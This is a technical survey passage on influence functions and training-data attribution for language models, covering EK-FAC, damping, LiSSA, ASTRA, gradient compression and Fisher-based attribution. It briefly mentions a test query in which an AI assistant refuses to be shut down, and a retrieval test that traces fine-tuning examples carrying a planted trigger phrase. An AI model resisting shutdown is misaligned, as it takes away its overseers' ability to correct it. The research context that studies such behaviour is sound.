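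They fitted only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention weights as fixed. EK-FAC can also be applied to the weight matrices inside attention layers, because they are ordinary linear maps, although Kreer and colleagues describe the method as unable to handle those layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) includes them in a test on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLP and attention layers. The reference scores came from conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that makes no assumption about layers or Kronecker products. EK-FAC scored 0.612 against this reference when it included the attention weights and 0.523 with the MLP layers alone. Even with the attention weights included, the structure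 of EK-FAC causes a sizeable error in this model.

Memory is another constraint. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores M² + P² + MP numbers in addition to the MP weights. If P is four times M, this extra storage is 5.25 times the size of the weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues therefore split A and S into two blocks each and ignored the correlations between the blocks. On an 810-million-parameter model, the same split lowered the correlation with the full EK-FAC scores only slightly.

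To check EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues compared its scores with the PBRF on regression and image tasks, using 500 training examples and ten test examples per task. They repeated the comparison for five queries on the 810-million-parameter language model, where they could only approximate the PBRF, by running an optimiser for many steps. EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as an iterative solver called LiSSA did, and was much faster with several queries. Both correlated with the PBRF better than a plain dot product of gradients did.

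The top-ranked sequences also differed. For the query in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down, the top result among 100,000 sequences with EK-FAC shared the phrase "as long as possible" with the query, while the top result with the dot product was a craft tutorial. This is good evidence that some curvature matrix is necessary, but it doesn't test whether EK-FAC predicts the effect of retraining, and EK-FAC wasn't compared with the PBRF for the larger models.

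### What each substitution costs

Hong and colleagues measured how much accuracy each substitution loses, using retraining as the reference. They trained small networks with tanh activations on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the data and retrained 50 times on each, so that averaging removed most of the seed noise from the LDS. They computed the exact Hessian and replaced it with the GGN, the block-diagonal GGN, EK-FAC and K-FAC in turn.

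To measure the error of an approximation Ĥ, they applied its inverse to training gradients v, multiplied the result by the true Hessian, and checked how closely this recovered v:

error = average of ‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖²

More accurate matrices generally gave a higher LDS. For an eight-layer network, the table shows how much each substitution contributed to the total increase in error and loss of LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC.

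| Substitution | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of error, 100 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 100 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 3.5% | 71.6% | 2.6% | 19.4% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| GGN to separate blocks | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 26.3% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Separate blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
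| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 58.1% | 24.0% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

The substitution that introduces the most error is often not the one that lowers LDS the most. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the GGN accounts for 3.5 per cent of the error but almost three quarters of the lost LDS, whereas going from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for 60 per cent of the error but less than a fifth of the lost LDS. After 100 epochs in a four-layer network, the GGN accounts for 0.17 per cent of the error and 40 per cent of the lost LDS.

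The error formula may explain part of this mismatch. For a direction with true curvature σ and estimated curvature σ̂, it adds (σ/σ̂ − 1)². An estimate ten times too small adds 81, while one ten times too large adds only 0.81. If the true curvature is −0.1 and the GGN gives 0.1, the formula adds 4, although the direction's contribution to the influence score has the wrong sign. A reversed sign therefore adds much less error than a contribution that has the right sign but is greatly exaggerated. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

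The GGN did less harm as training continued, as expected if the prediction errors were shrinking. After 1,000 epochs, the separation into blocks was the most harmful substitution, accounting for 47 per cent of a gap between the methods that had narrowed by then. In deeper networks, the links between layers were stronger and the directions used by EK-FAC and K-FAC matched the true ones less well.

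These shares may not carry over to language models, because Hong and colleagues did not test any transformers. They also discarded every direction whose curvature was below 0.0001 in size instead of using damping, and they did not try other thresholds. The shares also depend on the order of the substitutions, since each one starts from a matrix that the previous ones have changed. In small language models, the eigenvalue correction brought no clear gain over K-FAC, as a later section describes.

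### Damping trades variance for bias

In a direction with curvature σ, the undamped inverse multiplies the gradient by 1/σ. Damping changes the multiplier to 1/(σ + λ), which is a fraction

r = σ / (σ + λ)

of its undamped value. A small error in the estimate of σ changes the undamped multiplier by about 1/σ² times the error. With damping, this falls to 1/(σ + λ)² times the error, which is smaller by a factor of r². With λ = 0.01, the effects are as follows.

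| Curvature σ | Share of the multiplier that remains | Share of the noise that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.01% |

Damping has almost no effect in steep directions, but in flat directions it removes nearly all of the noise and the signal. Losing this signal biases the estimate if the target is the undamped influence, but not if the target is the PBRF with the same λ.

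Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature. The average can be far higher than the typical curvature. For example, if 1 per cent of the directions have a curvature of 100 and the rest have 0.01, the average is about 1 and λ is about 0.1. In the 99 per cent of directions with low curvature, the multiplier is then about 9 per cent of its undamped value.

Even with damping, the inverse gives flat directions more weight than steep ones. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, illustrate this with ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each. In OPT, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, unrelated sentences generally appeared more similar when compared by plain gradients than by damped influence. Klochkov and Liu suggest that the steep directions correspond to features common to most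 text, such as sentence structure, and that the inverse suppresses these and emphasises more specific content. They also show that, for a simple model that ignores word order, influence functions amount to a version of TF-IDF, a search formula that gives less weight to common words.

As λ grows, every multiplier approaches 1/λ and the ranking approaches that of the plain gradient dot product. The choice of λ therefore affects which documents rank highest, but there is no standard way to choose it. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats λ as a setting to tune. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the learning rate and the number of training steps, which gives values from 0.0009 to 0.10 in its experiments. Klochkov and Liu use 5 for their language models. These values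 can only be compared relative to each model's curvature.

### Why an unbiased matrix has a biased inverse

Even a curvature estimate that is correct on average gives an inverse that is too large on average. In the three-token example, the exact Fisher value for the third logit is 0.0099, but one sampled token gives 0.9801 with probability 0.01 and 0.0001 otherwise. With damping of 0.001, the exact inverse is 1/0.0109, or about 92. The inverse of the one-draw estimate is 1/0.9811, or about 1, with probability 0.01, and 1/0.0011, or about 909, otherwise. Its average is

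0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 909 ≈ 900

which is almost ten times too large. The cause is the shape of the function 1/x. An estimate that is too low raises the inverse by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. For small errors, the average inverse exceeds the true one by about

Var(F̂) / (F + λ)³

where F̂ is the estimate of the true value F. Averaging more draws before inverting reduces the bias, and so does stronger damping:

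| Draws averaged before inverting | Average inverse, λ = 0.001 | Average inverse, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 9.90 |
| 10 | 823 | 9.51 |
| 100 | 378 | 9.17 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 9.11 |
| Exact Fisher value | 92 | 9.10 |

With λ = 0.1, a single draw comes within 9 per cent of the damped target. But the undamped inverse is 101, so damping has reduced the multiplier to an eleventh of that. Stronger damping reduces the error from noise but introduces more error of its own.

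The order of averaging and inversion also matters. Averaging the influence scores from 1,000 separate one-draw fits would reliably give about 900, whereas averaging the 1,000 curvature estimates first and inverting once gives about 101. Someone who refits EK-FAC with several sets of sampled labels should therefore average the matrices before inverting, rather than average the scores.

Limited text has a similar effect even when the labels cause no noise. A matrix built directly from a million gradients has nonzero curvature in at most a million directions, so in a layer with 400 million weights, more than 99 per cent of directions would receive the maximum multiplier of 1/λ. K-FAC and EK-FAC avoid this by estimating far fewer numbers, but their Kronecker structure introduces bias.

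They do not avoid the problem completely, because A is also an estimate. If the activations were Gaussian, the inverse of A from n independent tokens would be too large on average by a factor of

n / (n − M − 1)

where M is the number of inputs to the layer. For 10,000 inputs, the factor is 2 with 20,000 tokens and 1.01 with a million. Within a layer, this factor is the same in every direction and would not change the ranking, but it gives layers with many inputs too much weight in the total score. Neighbouring tokens in real text are correlated, so a million tokens of text are worth fewer than a million independent ones.

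### LiSSA

Iterative solvers need no assumption about layers or Kronecker products. The random procedure that Koh and Liang repeated ten times in their experiments is LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. For a query gradient v, it starts with r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + [I − α(G̃ⱼ + λI)] rⱼ₋₁

where G̃ⱼ is an estimate of the GGN from a small batch of data and α is a step size. If α is small enough, αrⱼ settles around (G + λI)⁻¹v. LiSSA never stores the matrix, because it only needs the product of G̃ⱼ with a vector. However, each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate results can take thousands of steps, and every query needs its own run.

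*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that LiSSA's steps are identical to those of stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic function whose minimum is at the desired product, which helps explain how LiSSA handles noise. With a fresh batch at every step, the noise in G̃ⱼ is independent of rⱼ₋₁, so the average of rⱼ follows the path rⱼ would take with the exact matrix. In the three-token example, LiSSA's average result would approach 92, even using the same one-draw estimates that gave an average inverse of 900.

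The result is biased if the solver stops early. In a direction with curvature σ, the multiplier after J terms of the series is

[1 − (1 − α(σ + λ))ᴶ] / (σ + λ)

If the highest curvature is 100, the step size α must be about 0.01. After 5,000 steps, a direction where σ + λ is 1 has converged fully, but one where σ + λ is 0.01 has reached only 39 per cent of its final value. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps acts roughly like adding 1/(αJ) to the damping λ. That extra damping is 0.02 here, so setting λ to 0.001 has about the same effect as using 0.021.

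LiSSA can also fail to converge. *HyperINF* (2024) notes that users often assume it converges after a reasonable number of steps, although other work has questioned this. Klochkov and Liu identify batch size as one cause of failure. Suppose α is 0.5, there is no damping, and one training example in a hundred has a curvature of 100 while the others have none, so the average curvature is 1. With one example per batch, a step leaves the error unchanged 99 per cent of the time and multiplies it by −49 otherwise. The average error halves at every step, but the average squared error grows 25-fold, so a single run can give a useless estimate even though the average over runs converges. With 100 examples per batch, the average squared error also roughly halves at every step.

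Klochkov and Liu derive a minimum batch size from two properties of the GGN, its largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues). With λ = 5, they recommend these settings for three language models:

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Largest step size | Minimum tokens per batch | Minimum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 780 | 0.001 | 30 | 500 |
| Llama-1 7B | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 | 1,000 |
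| Mistral 7B | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 | 2,000 |

One ordinary text per batch meets these minimums, and larger batches reduce the remaining noise. The number of steps is more of an obstacle because it is inversely proportional to λ. For Mistral 7B, lowering λ from 5 to 0.05 would increase the steps from 2,000 to 200,000.

Klochkov and Liu checked LiSSA against the PBRF only on image classifiers. For some training images the two agreed closely, and for others both were near zero. In a few cases both were large but disagreed, perhaps because the PBRF had moved the model too far for a local approximation to hold.

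### ASTRA

EK-FAC is fast but biased, while LiSSA can be accurate but converges slowly in flat directions. Wang and colleagues combine them in a method called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC answer and repeatedly corrects it:

u ← u + α(P + λI)⁻¹ [v − (G̃ + λI)u]

P is the EK-FAC matrix and G̃ is again an estimate of the GGN from a small batch. The term in square brackets measures how far u is from solving (G + λI)u = v. ASTRA applies the EK-FAC inverse to this discrepancy and adds a multiple of the result to u. The average correction is zero only when u solves the equation, so errors in P affect how fast the method converges but not the average result it converges to.

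Suppose the true damped curvature in some direction is 1 and v is also 1, so the right answer is 1. If EK-FAC estimates the curvature as 2, the starting value is 0.5. With a step size α of 1, ASTRA's next values are 0.75 and 0.875, and the error halves each time. If EK-FAC estimates the curvature as 0.1, the starting value is 10, and with α = 1 the next value would be −80. With α = 0.05, the error halves at each step again. ASTRA therefore needs small steps where EK-FAC underestimates the curvature.

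Because ASTRA works with the GGN itself, it corrects the errors introduced by treating layers separately, assuming a Kronecker structure and sampling one label per input. It does not restore what the GGN omits from the Hessian or remove the effect of damping.

Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC by retraining on random halves of the data, with the same damping for both. ASTRA had a higher LDS in almost all settings. It reached about 0.5 in many of them, and averaging the scores over models trained with different seeds often raised the LDS to 0.6. The gain over EK-FAC was largest for a convolutional image classifier, where the averaged ASTRA scores had an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. But EK-FAC makes two extra assumptions for convolutional layers, so the gain may be smaller for transformers.

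The only language model in the comparison was GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on 4,656 passages from Wikipedia. Measuring the true effects took 1,000 fine-tuning runs. As in Grosse and colleagues' work, the scores covered only the MLP layers, so the experiment does not measure how much influence passes through the attention weights.

ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps on the smaller tasks, and the same step size worked for four different data sets. Without the EK-FAC matrix, the best step size varied between data sets by a factor of up to 100, and the LDS was very sensitive to it.

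Wang and colleagues also tested whether flat directions matter for accuracy. On two image data sets, they set λ to 0.0001 and computed influence scores using only directions with curvature above a threshold, which they lowered from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS rose substantially as they included flatter directions. It also kept rising as the solver converged in those directions, long after it had converged in the steep ones. Flat directions therefore contain much of the useful signal, although sampling noise also damages the inverse most in those directions. Heavy damping may make scores more stable from run to run but worse at predicting the effect of retraining.

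A more accurate inverse does not always help much by itself. On the Fashion-MNIST data set, most of ASTRA's advantage appeared only after averaging over seeds, which suggests that randomness in training was the larger source of error there. ASTRA also adds a few hundred steps for every query. In a search through a whole training set, however, much of the computation goes into the gradients of the candidate documents, and neither EK-FAC nor ASTRA reduces that computation.

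## Compressing and sparsifying training gradients

A training document's gradient does not depend on the query, so one could compute it once, store it and reuse it for every later query, but gradients are large. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) gives the size of a single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model as 16 GB in half precision, which uses two bytes per number. Gradients for a million documents would take up 16 petabytes.

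Researchers shrink gradients in three main ways. Random projection replaces a gradient with a much shorter list of randomly weighted sums of its entries. Coordinate selection keeps some entries and discards the rest. Token selection computes the gradient at each position without the tokens to which the model assigns very low probability.

### Why random projection preserves inner products

Let P be a matrix with k rows and one column per parameter, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/k. Instead of a gradient g, one stores the k numbers Pg. For a single row r of P and two gradients g and g′,

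(r·g)(r·g′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢ rⱼ gᵢ g′ⱼ

On average, rᵢrⱼ is 1/k when i equals j and zero otherwise, so the average of this product is (g·g′)/k. Adding up the k rows gives g·g′, which means that the projected inner product is unbiased. For normally distributed entries, Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, give its variance as

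(1/k) [‖g‖² ‖g′‖² + (g·g′)²]

The number of parameters does not appear in this formula, so a few thousand numbers can sometimes stand in for billions. The relative error does depend on the cosine similarity c of the two gradients. It equals √((1 + 1/c²)/k), which gives these values:

| Cosine similarity | Relative error, k = 4,096 | Relative error, k = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
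| 0.1 | 16% | 3.9% |
| 0.01 | 156% | 39% |

Projection therefore preserves the scores of closely aligned gradients well, but it can scramble the order of documents that are only weakly related to the query.

### Projection and the inverse curvature matrix

An influence score has an inverse curvature matrix between the two gradients. One can multiply the query gradient by the full inverse first and project the result. The score is then an ordinary inner product and the argument above still holds, but this requires a full-size inverse such as EK-FAC. Many methods instead project the gradients first and build a small curvature matrix from them, so the score becomes

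(Pg)ᵀ (PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Pg′)

The random matrix is now also inside the inverse, so the score is no longer unbiased. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 1 and 0.01, and the projection adds the two entries of each gradient with random signs. The gradient (0, 1) has an undamped influence on itself of 1/0.01, or 100. Its projection is 1 or −1, and the projected curvature is 1.01, so the projected score is 0.99 for any choice of signs. This is about a hundred times too small, even though the projection exactly preserves the gradient's inner product with itself.

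Papers on projected influence often appeal to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which a random projection approximately preserves the distances between n vectors if k is of the order of log n. In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that this guarantee is not enough when the formula contains an inverse, and they derive sufficient conditions. Their main results assume that both gradients lie in the range of F, meaning neither has a component in a direction where F has zero curvature.

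Without damping, the projected scores are exact if the projection maps different vectors in the range of F to different results. Otherwise, no bound on the relative error can hold for all gradients. Keeping the results different requires each projected gradient to have at least as many numbers as the rank of F, the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. For a large network, the rank of a matrix built from training gradients is usually close to the number of training examples, so with a million examples, each projected gradient would need about a million numbers.

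Damping relaxes this requirement. The necessary size then depends on the effective dimension,

d_λ = Σⱼ σⱼ / (σⱼ + λ)

where σⱼ is the curvature in direction j. A steep direction adds almost 1 to the sum and a very flat one almost nothing. If 100 directions have a curvature of 100 and another 9,900 have a curvature of 0.01, the rank is 10,000, but with λ = 0.1 the effective dimension is only 1,000. Hu and colleagues prove that a projection of size

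k of the order of (d_λ + log(1/δ)) / ε²

keeps the error of every score below ε√(τ(g) τ(g′)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Here τ(g) is the undamped influence of a gradient on itself. They also prove that for Gaussian projections, a smaller order of k is not sufficient in the worst case.

This guarantee is weak in flat directions because it bounds the error in a damped score relative to undamped scores. With λ = 1, the gradient (0, 1) from the two-parameter example has a damped influence on itself of 0.99. Its undamped influence is 100, so with ε = 0.1 the guarantee allows an error of 10.

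Query gradients can also violate the range condition. The part of a query gradient outside the range of F has no effect on the exact score, but projection mixes it with the rest, adding an error that Hu and colleagues call leakage. Their bound on leakage again requires a projection size proportional to the rank, and it gets looser as λ shrinks. For K-FAC, projecting activations and backpropagated gradients separately saves memory, but halving ε then multiplies the required projection size by 16 instead of 4. The theory does not cover EK-FAC, because the eigenvalue correction breaks the structure that the proofs rely on.

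Hu and colleagues tested the predictions on three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each. The projection error began to fall once k reached roughly the effective dimension, and a k between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension was enough to approach the best LDS. However, the projection was most accurate at a stronger damping than the one that gave the best LDS. Strong damping makes a score easier to compress partly by suppressing the flat directions, where Wang and colleagues found much of the useful signal. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend first using a large projection to choose the λ with the best LDS, then deciding how large k needs to be.

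### GraSS

A dense projection multiplies every entry of a gradient by k random numbers, which is slow. Three of the same researchers had already worked on a faster method, GraSS, which Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GRASS*, describe in two steps:

1. Keep a fixed set of k′ entries of the gradient and discard the rest.
2. Give each remaining entry a random sign and add it to one of k randomly chosen slots, where k is smaller than k′.

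If the kept entries 3, −1, 2 and 5 have signs +, −, + and − and slots 1, 2, 1 and 2, the method stores 3 + 2 = 5 in slot 1 and 1 − 5 = −4 in slot 2. The choice of entries, signs and slots is the same for all documents and queries. The random signs make the cross-terms in step 2 cancel on average, as in a dense projection.

Step 1 is riskier. The entries can be selected at random, but this usually drops an entry that contributes most of an inner product. Alternatively, an optimiser can choose the set that maximises the correlation between gradient dot products before and after selection. This objective contains no curvature matrix, so the optimiser may discard entries that matter only after multiplication by the inverse curvature matrix.

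For linear layers, a variant called FactGraSS avoids computing the full gradient. It keeps k′ entries of the input activations a and k′ entries of the output gradients d, multiplies them to obtain a small block of the gradient, and applies step 2 to that block. LoGra, an earlier method, instead applies a dense random projection to a and d separately.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, by retraining on 50 random halves of the data. They chose the damping separately for each method and size.

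| Method | LDS, 256 numbers per layer | LDS, 1,024 numbers | LDS, 4,096 numbers | Compression time, 4,096 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.234 | 22.2 s |
| FactGraSS, random selection | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.236 | 6.3 s |
| FactGraSS, optimised selection | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.238 | 6.3 s |
| Random selection alone | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.239 | 5.6 s |

The number of stored values mattered far more than the method. At 4,096 values, the methods' LDS scores differ by less than the margin of error of about 0.015 in Quirke and colleagues' larger test. Random selection alone did as well as the other methods at that size, and Hu and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this. But it did worse on a transformer that generates music, where it reached an LDS of 0.147 with 8,192 values, compared with 0.341 for GraSS with random selection and 0.401 for a fast dense projection.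 The dense projection took a hundred times as long as GraSS.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FactGraSS compressed about 74,000 tokens per second on a single processor, compared with 27,000 for LoGra. But computing, compressing and saving the gradients together ran only about 17 per cent faster, at around 8,700 tokens per second, because compression was a small part of the work. At that speed, a billion tokens take about 32 hours.

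There is little evidence that the estimates are accurate for the 8-billion-parameter model. For a prompt about improving data privacy, Hu and colleagues show a training passage on jailed journalists that mentions privacy policies. They had removed outliers and picked the most relevant passages from the top ten, so readers cannot judge the ranking from this example.

### One-bit storage and the best linear compression

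Heo and colleagues asked which k numbers one should store when the future queries are unknown. Their answer starts by dividing the inverse curvature matrix equally between the two gradients:

t = (G + λI)^(−1/2) ∇L(z), q = (G + λI)^(−1/2) ∇f

These are the half-whitened gradients, and the influence score is their inner product, q·t, up to sign. Compressing t linearly and then reconstructing it linearly replaces it with Rt, where R is a matrix of rank at most k, so the error in the score is q·(t − Rt). For each training example, Heo and colleagues take the largest squared error over all queries for which q has length at most 1, then average over the examples.

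The error is largest when the query points in the same direction as the lost part, t − Rt, so the largest squared error is ‖t − Rt‖². Principal component analysis (PCA) minimises the average of this worst-case squared error by finding the k directions in which the half-whitened training gradients have the largest mean square. By this measure, storing each gradient's coordinates along these directions is optimal among all linear compressions to k numbers.

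PCA is optimal for an average over training examples, so it can lose information about rare documents. Suppose one document in 10,000 has a coordinate of 10 along some direction and the others have zero, so the mean square is 0.01. Along another direction, every document has a coordinate of 1, so the mean square is 1. PCA discards the rare document's direction first, even if an investigator is looking for that document.

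PCA on full gradients is too expensive for a large model, so Heo and colleagues approximate it for each weight matrix:

1. Fit EK-FAC, keep the directions with the highest curvature (262,144 of them in their larger models), and divide the gradient's coordinate along each by √(σ + λ).
2. Apply PCA to these coordinates for about 10,000 training examples, and keep the top k directions.
3. For each training gradient, store only the sign of each of the k coordinates, along with their average absolute value.

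The coordinates 3, −1 and 2, for example, become +, − and + with a scale of 2, which stands for 2, −2 and 2. The query gradient keeps its full precision. With k = 2,048, the method shrinks a gradient of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 62.4 GB to 116 KB. The PCA matrices take up another 481 GB, but every document shares them. Building the store takes 0.25 seconds per document, slightly less than with LoGra.

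On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues' method predicted retraining results better with 96 KB per example than LoGra, GraSS and another compression method did with 1,536 KB. Retraining OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they instead measured how closely the compressed scores reproduced EK-FAC's rankings of 1,000 training examples for 100 queries. With less than 16 KB per example, their method was competitive with methods that used over a hundred times as much storage.

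A method that uses EK-FAC to compress gradients naturally has an advantage when it is judged by agreement with EK-FAC. To check for this, Heo and colleagues applied the same half-whitening to LoGra and GraSS on the 7-billion-parameter model, and their own method still agreed better with EK-FAC. Ranking 1,000 examples is also easier than searching a whole corpus, where a tiny error can push a document out of the top 20.

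Rounding to one bit did little harm. On GPT-2, the one-bit scores had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.92 with scores from the same coordinates in 16 bits. For LoGra, the corresponding correlation was 0.60 or 0.75 at the smallest size, depending on the projection method, and fell to 0.09 or −0.36 at 96 KB. Heo and colleagues suggest that half-whitening makes the coordinates more similar in size, so a sign and a shared scale describe them better.

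The loss from step 1 is harder to judge. Step 1 keeps well under 1 per cent of the directions in an average weight matrix of the 32-billion-parameter model, and it drops the flattest ones. Comparing the result with damped EK-FAC scores cannot reveal an error that the damping has already introduced into those scores.

### RISE

The one-bit experiments left out the output layer, whereas RISE, the method of Ran and colleagues, uses nothing else. The output layer multiplies the final hidden state h by a matrix W to produce the logits. For one position, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

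∇L = r hᵀ, with r = p − e

where p contains the model's probabilities and e is 1 for the true next token and 0 elsewhere. Both r and h are available from an ordinary forward pass, so RISE needs no backward pass through the network. The inner product of two such gradients is (r·r′)(h·h′), which is large when both the prediction errors and the hidden states are similar.

The residual r has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, but most entries are tiny. In the three-token example, if the third token is correct, r is (0.90, 0.09, −0.99). Dropping the middle entry discards 9 per cent of the probability but only 0.45 per cent of the squared length, or energy, of r. Ran and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept the 128 most likely tokens plus the true one, which together contained 85.6 per cent of the probability and 99.6 per cent of the residual energy. Without the true token,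 whose entry is often the largest, the share of energy fell to 95.9 per cent.

RISE also uses a second version of the error, Wᵀr, which treats tokens with similar output weights as similar. For the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", this moved "Feline dozing on coverlet" from sixth place to fourth, above two advertisements that merely shared words with the query. When truncated to 128 tokens plus the true one, Wᵀr had a mean cosine similarity of 0.993 with the dense version across eight runs of Pythia and OLMo models. Its average relative error was 21.6 per cent, but some of this was a difference in length, which RISE later removes by rescaling. In their retrieval experiments, Ran and colleagues kept a variable number of tokens rather than a fixed 128. RISE then compresses r, Wᵀr and h with random signs and slots, as GraSS does.

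The 99.6 per cent and 0.993 figures show that ignoring unlikely tokens hardly changes the output layer's gradient, but they don't measure what is lost by ignoring every other layer. Ran and colleagues treat this loss as a separate bias that more tokens or a larger projection cannot reduce. They estimate that the output layer accounts for about 30 per cent of the squared gradient in typical large models, so RISE keeps 99.6 per cent of that share and none of the rest. For example, a French and an English document that state the same fact might change the same weights in the middle of the network but have few output tokens in common, so RISE might miss the similarity.

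RISE also omits the curvature matrix. Ran and colleagues defend this by pointing out that Hong and colleagues demonstrated the value of better Hessians only on small, non-transformer networks. But a curvature matrix also improved the match with the PBRF in the transformer that Grosse and colleagues tested.

The tests of RISE mostly measure retrieval. Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 5,000 examples, 438 of which contained the trigger "howdy!", then used outputs containing the trigger to search for those examples. Among the top-ranked results, RISE had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.996, compared with 0.653 for TrackStar. This is an easy case for an output-layer method, because a text search could find the trigger. When they hid the examples among a million web documents and used a 32-billion-parameter model, only 5.9 per cent of RISE's top ten results contained the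 trigger, still about twice the 3.0 per cent for keyword ranking.

### A discarded coordinate that carries the influence

Compression can preserve almost all of a gradient's energy and still lose much of the influence. Suppose a model has a steep coordinate with curvature 100 and a flat one with curvature 0.001. The query's loss gradient is (10, 0.1), document A's is (10, 0.1) and document B's is (12, −0.1). Dropping the flat coordinate keeps 99.99 per cent of the energy of A's gradient, and the compressed gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.99995 with the original.

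The steep coordinate contributes 10 × 10 / 100 = 1 to A's score, and the flat one contributes 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.001 = 10. The results below use the sign convention in which helpful documents have positive scores.

| Calculation | Score of A | Score of B | Flat coordinate's share of A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep coordinate only, no damping | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0% |
| Both coordinates, no damping | 11.00 | −8.80 | 91% |
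| Both coordinates, λ = 0.01 | 1.91 | 0.29 | 48% |
| Both coordinates, λ = 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 9% |

B ranks above A if the flat coordinate is discarded, but B is harmful if the coordinate is kept and no damping is applied. Damping of 0.1 makes the flat coordinate nearly irrelevant, so a test against scores with that much damping would show only a small loss from discarding it.

Half-whitened PCA could still discard the flat coordinate. Suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated and each one's curvature equals its mean squared training gradient. With λ = 0.01, the half-whitened mean square is 1.00 for the steep coordinate and 0.09 for the flat one. Compressing to one number would therefore keep the steep coordinate, although the flat one supplies nearly half of A's damped score.

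## Fisher-based attribution to inputs and internal features

Attribution to prompt words or internal features uses the Fisher matrix without inverting it, so the scores depend mostly on steep directions rather than flat ones. Approximations that drop part of the matrix usually make the scores too small.

### Carrying the Fisher matrix back through the network

A language model computes its logits by multiplying the final hidden state by an output matrix W. With respect to that hidden state, the Fisher matrix of the next-token distribution is

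H = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W

In this section, H stands for this output Fisher matrix and not for the Hessian. Now take an earlier vector, such as the embedding of one prompt token or the hidden state at a middle layer, and hold the rest of the context fixed. Let J be the Jacobian of the final hidden state with respect to that vector. A small change δ in the vector becomes a change of about Jδ in the final hidden state, so

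KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

G, the pulled-back Fisher matrix, contains only first derivatives of the network. The network's curvature first enters in the third-order term, so it matters only for larger changes.

The sensitivity along a direction v, vᵀGv, has a simple interpretation. Moving along v changes each logit at some rate, and vᵀGv is the variance of those rates under the model's probabilities. For the model that gives three tokens probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, three possible directions have these sensitivities:

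| Rates of change of the three logits | Sensitivity vᵀGv |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 0.334 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 |

The last direction has no effect because softmax ignores a shift that all the logits share.

A short push along an eigenvector of G with a large eigenvalue changes the predictions a great deal. A push of length r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ produces a divergence of about ½r²λ. If one eigenvalue is 100 and another is 0.01, the push along the second eigenvector must be a hundred times longer to have the same effect.

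In real models, a few directions account for most of the sensitivity. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed G for GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. Its median effective rank, a count of directions that gives less weight to those with small eigenvalues, was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. For two models with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions, it was between three and six, but this calculation covered only the 50 steepest directions. They also chose contexts in which the three likeliest tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.7, so ordinary text may give a less concentrated matrix.

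The eigenvalues also depend on the units of the hidden state. Doubling one coordinate and halving the weights that read it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but divides the sensitivity to that coordinate by four. The predicted divergence for a given change to the hidden state stays the same, because the change's component in that coordinate also doubles. Picozzi points out more generally that Euclidean lengths inside a network depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, while the output distribution does not.

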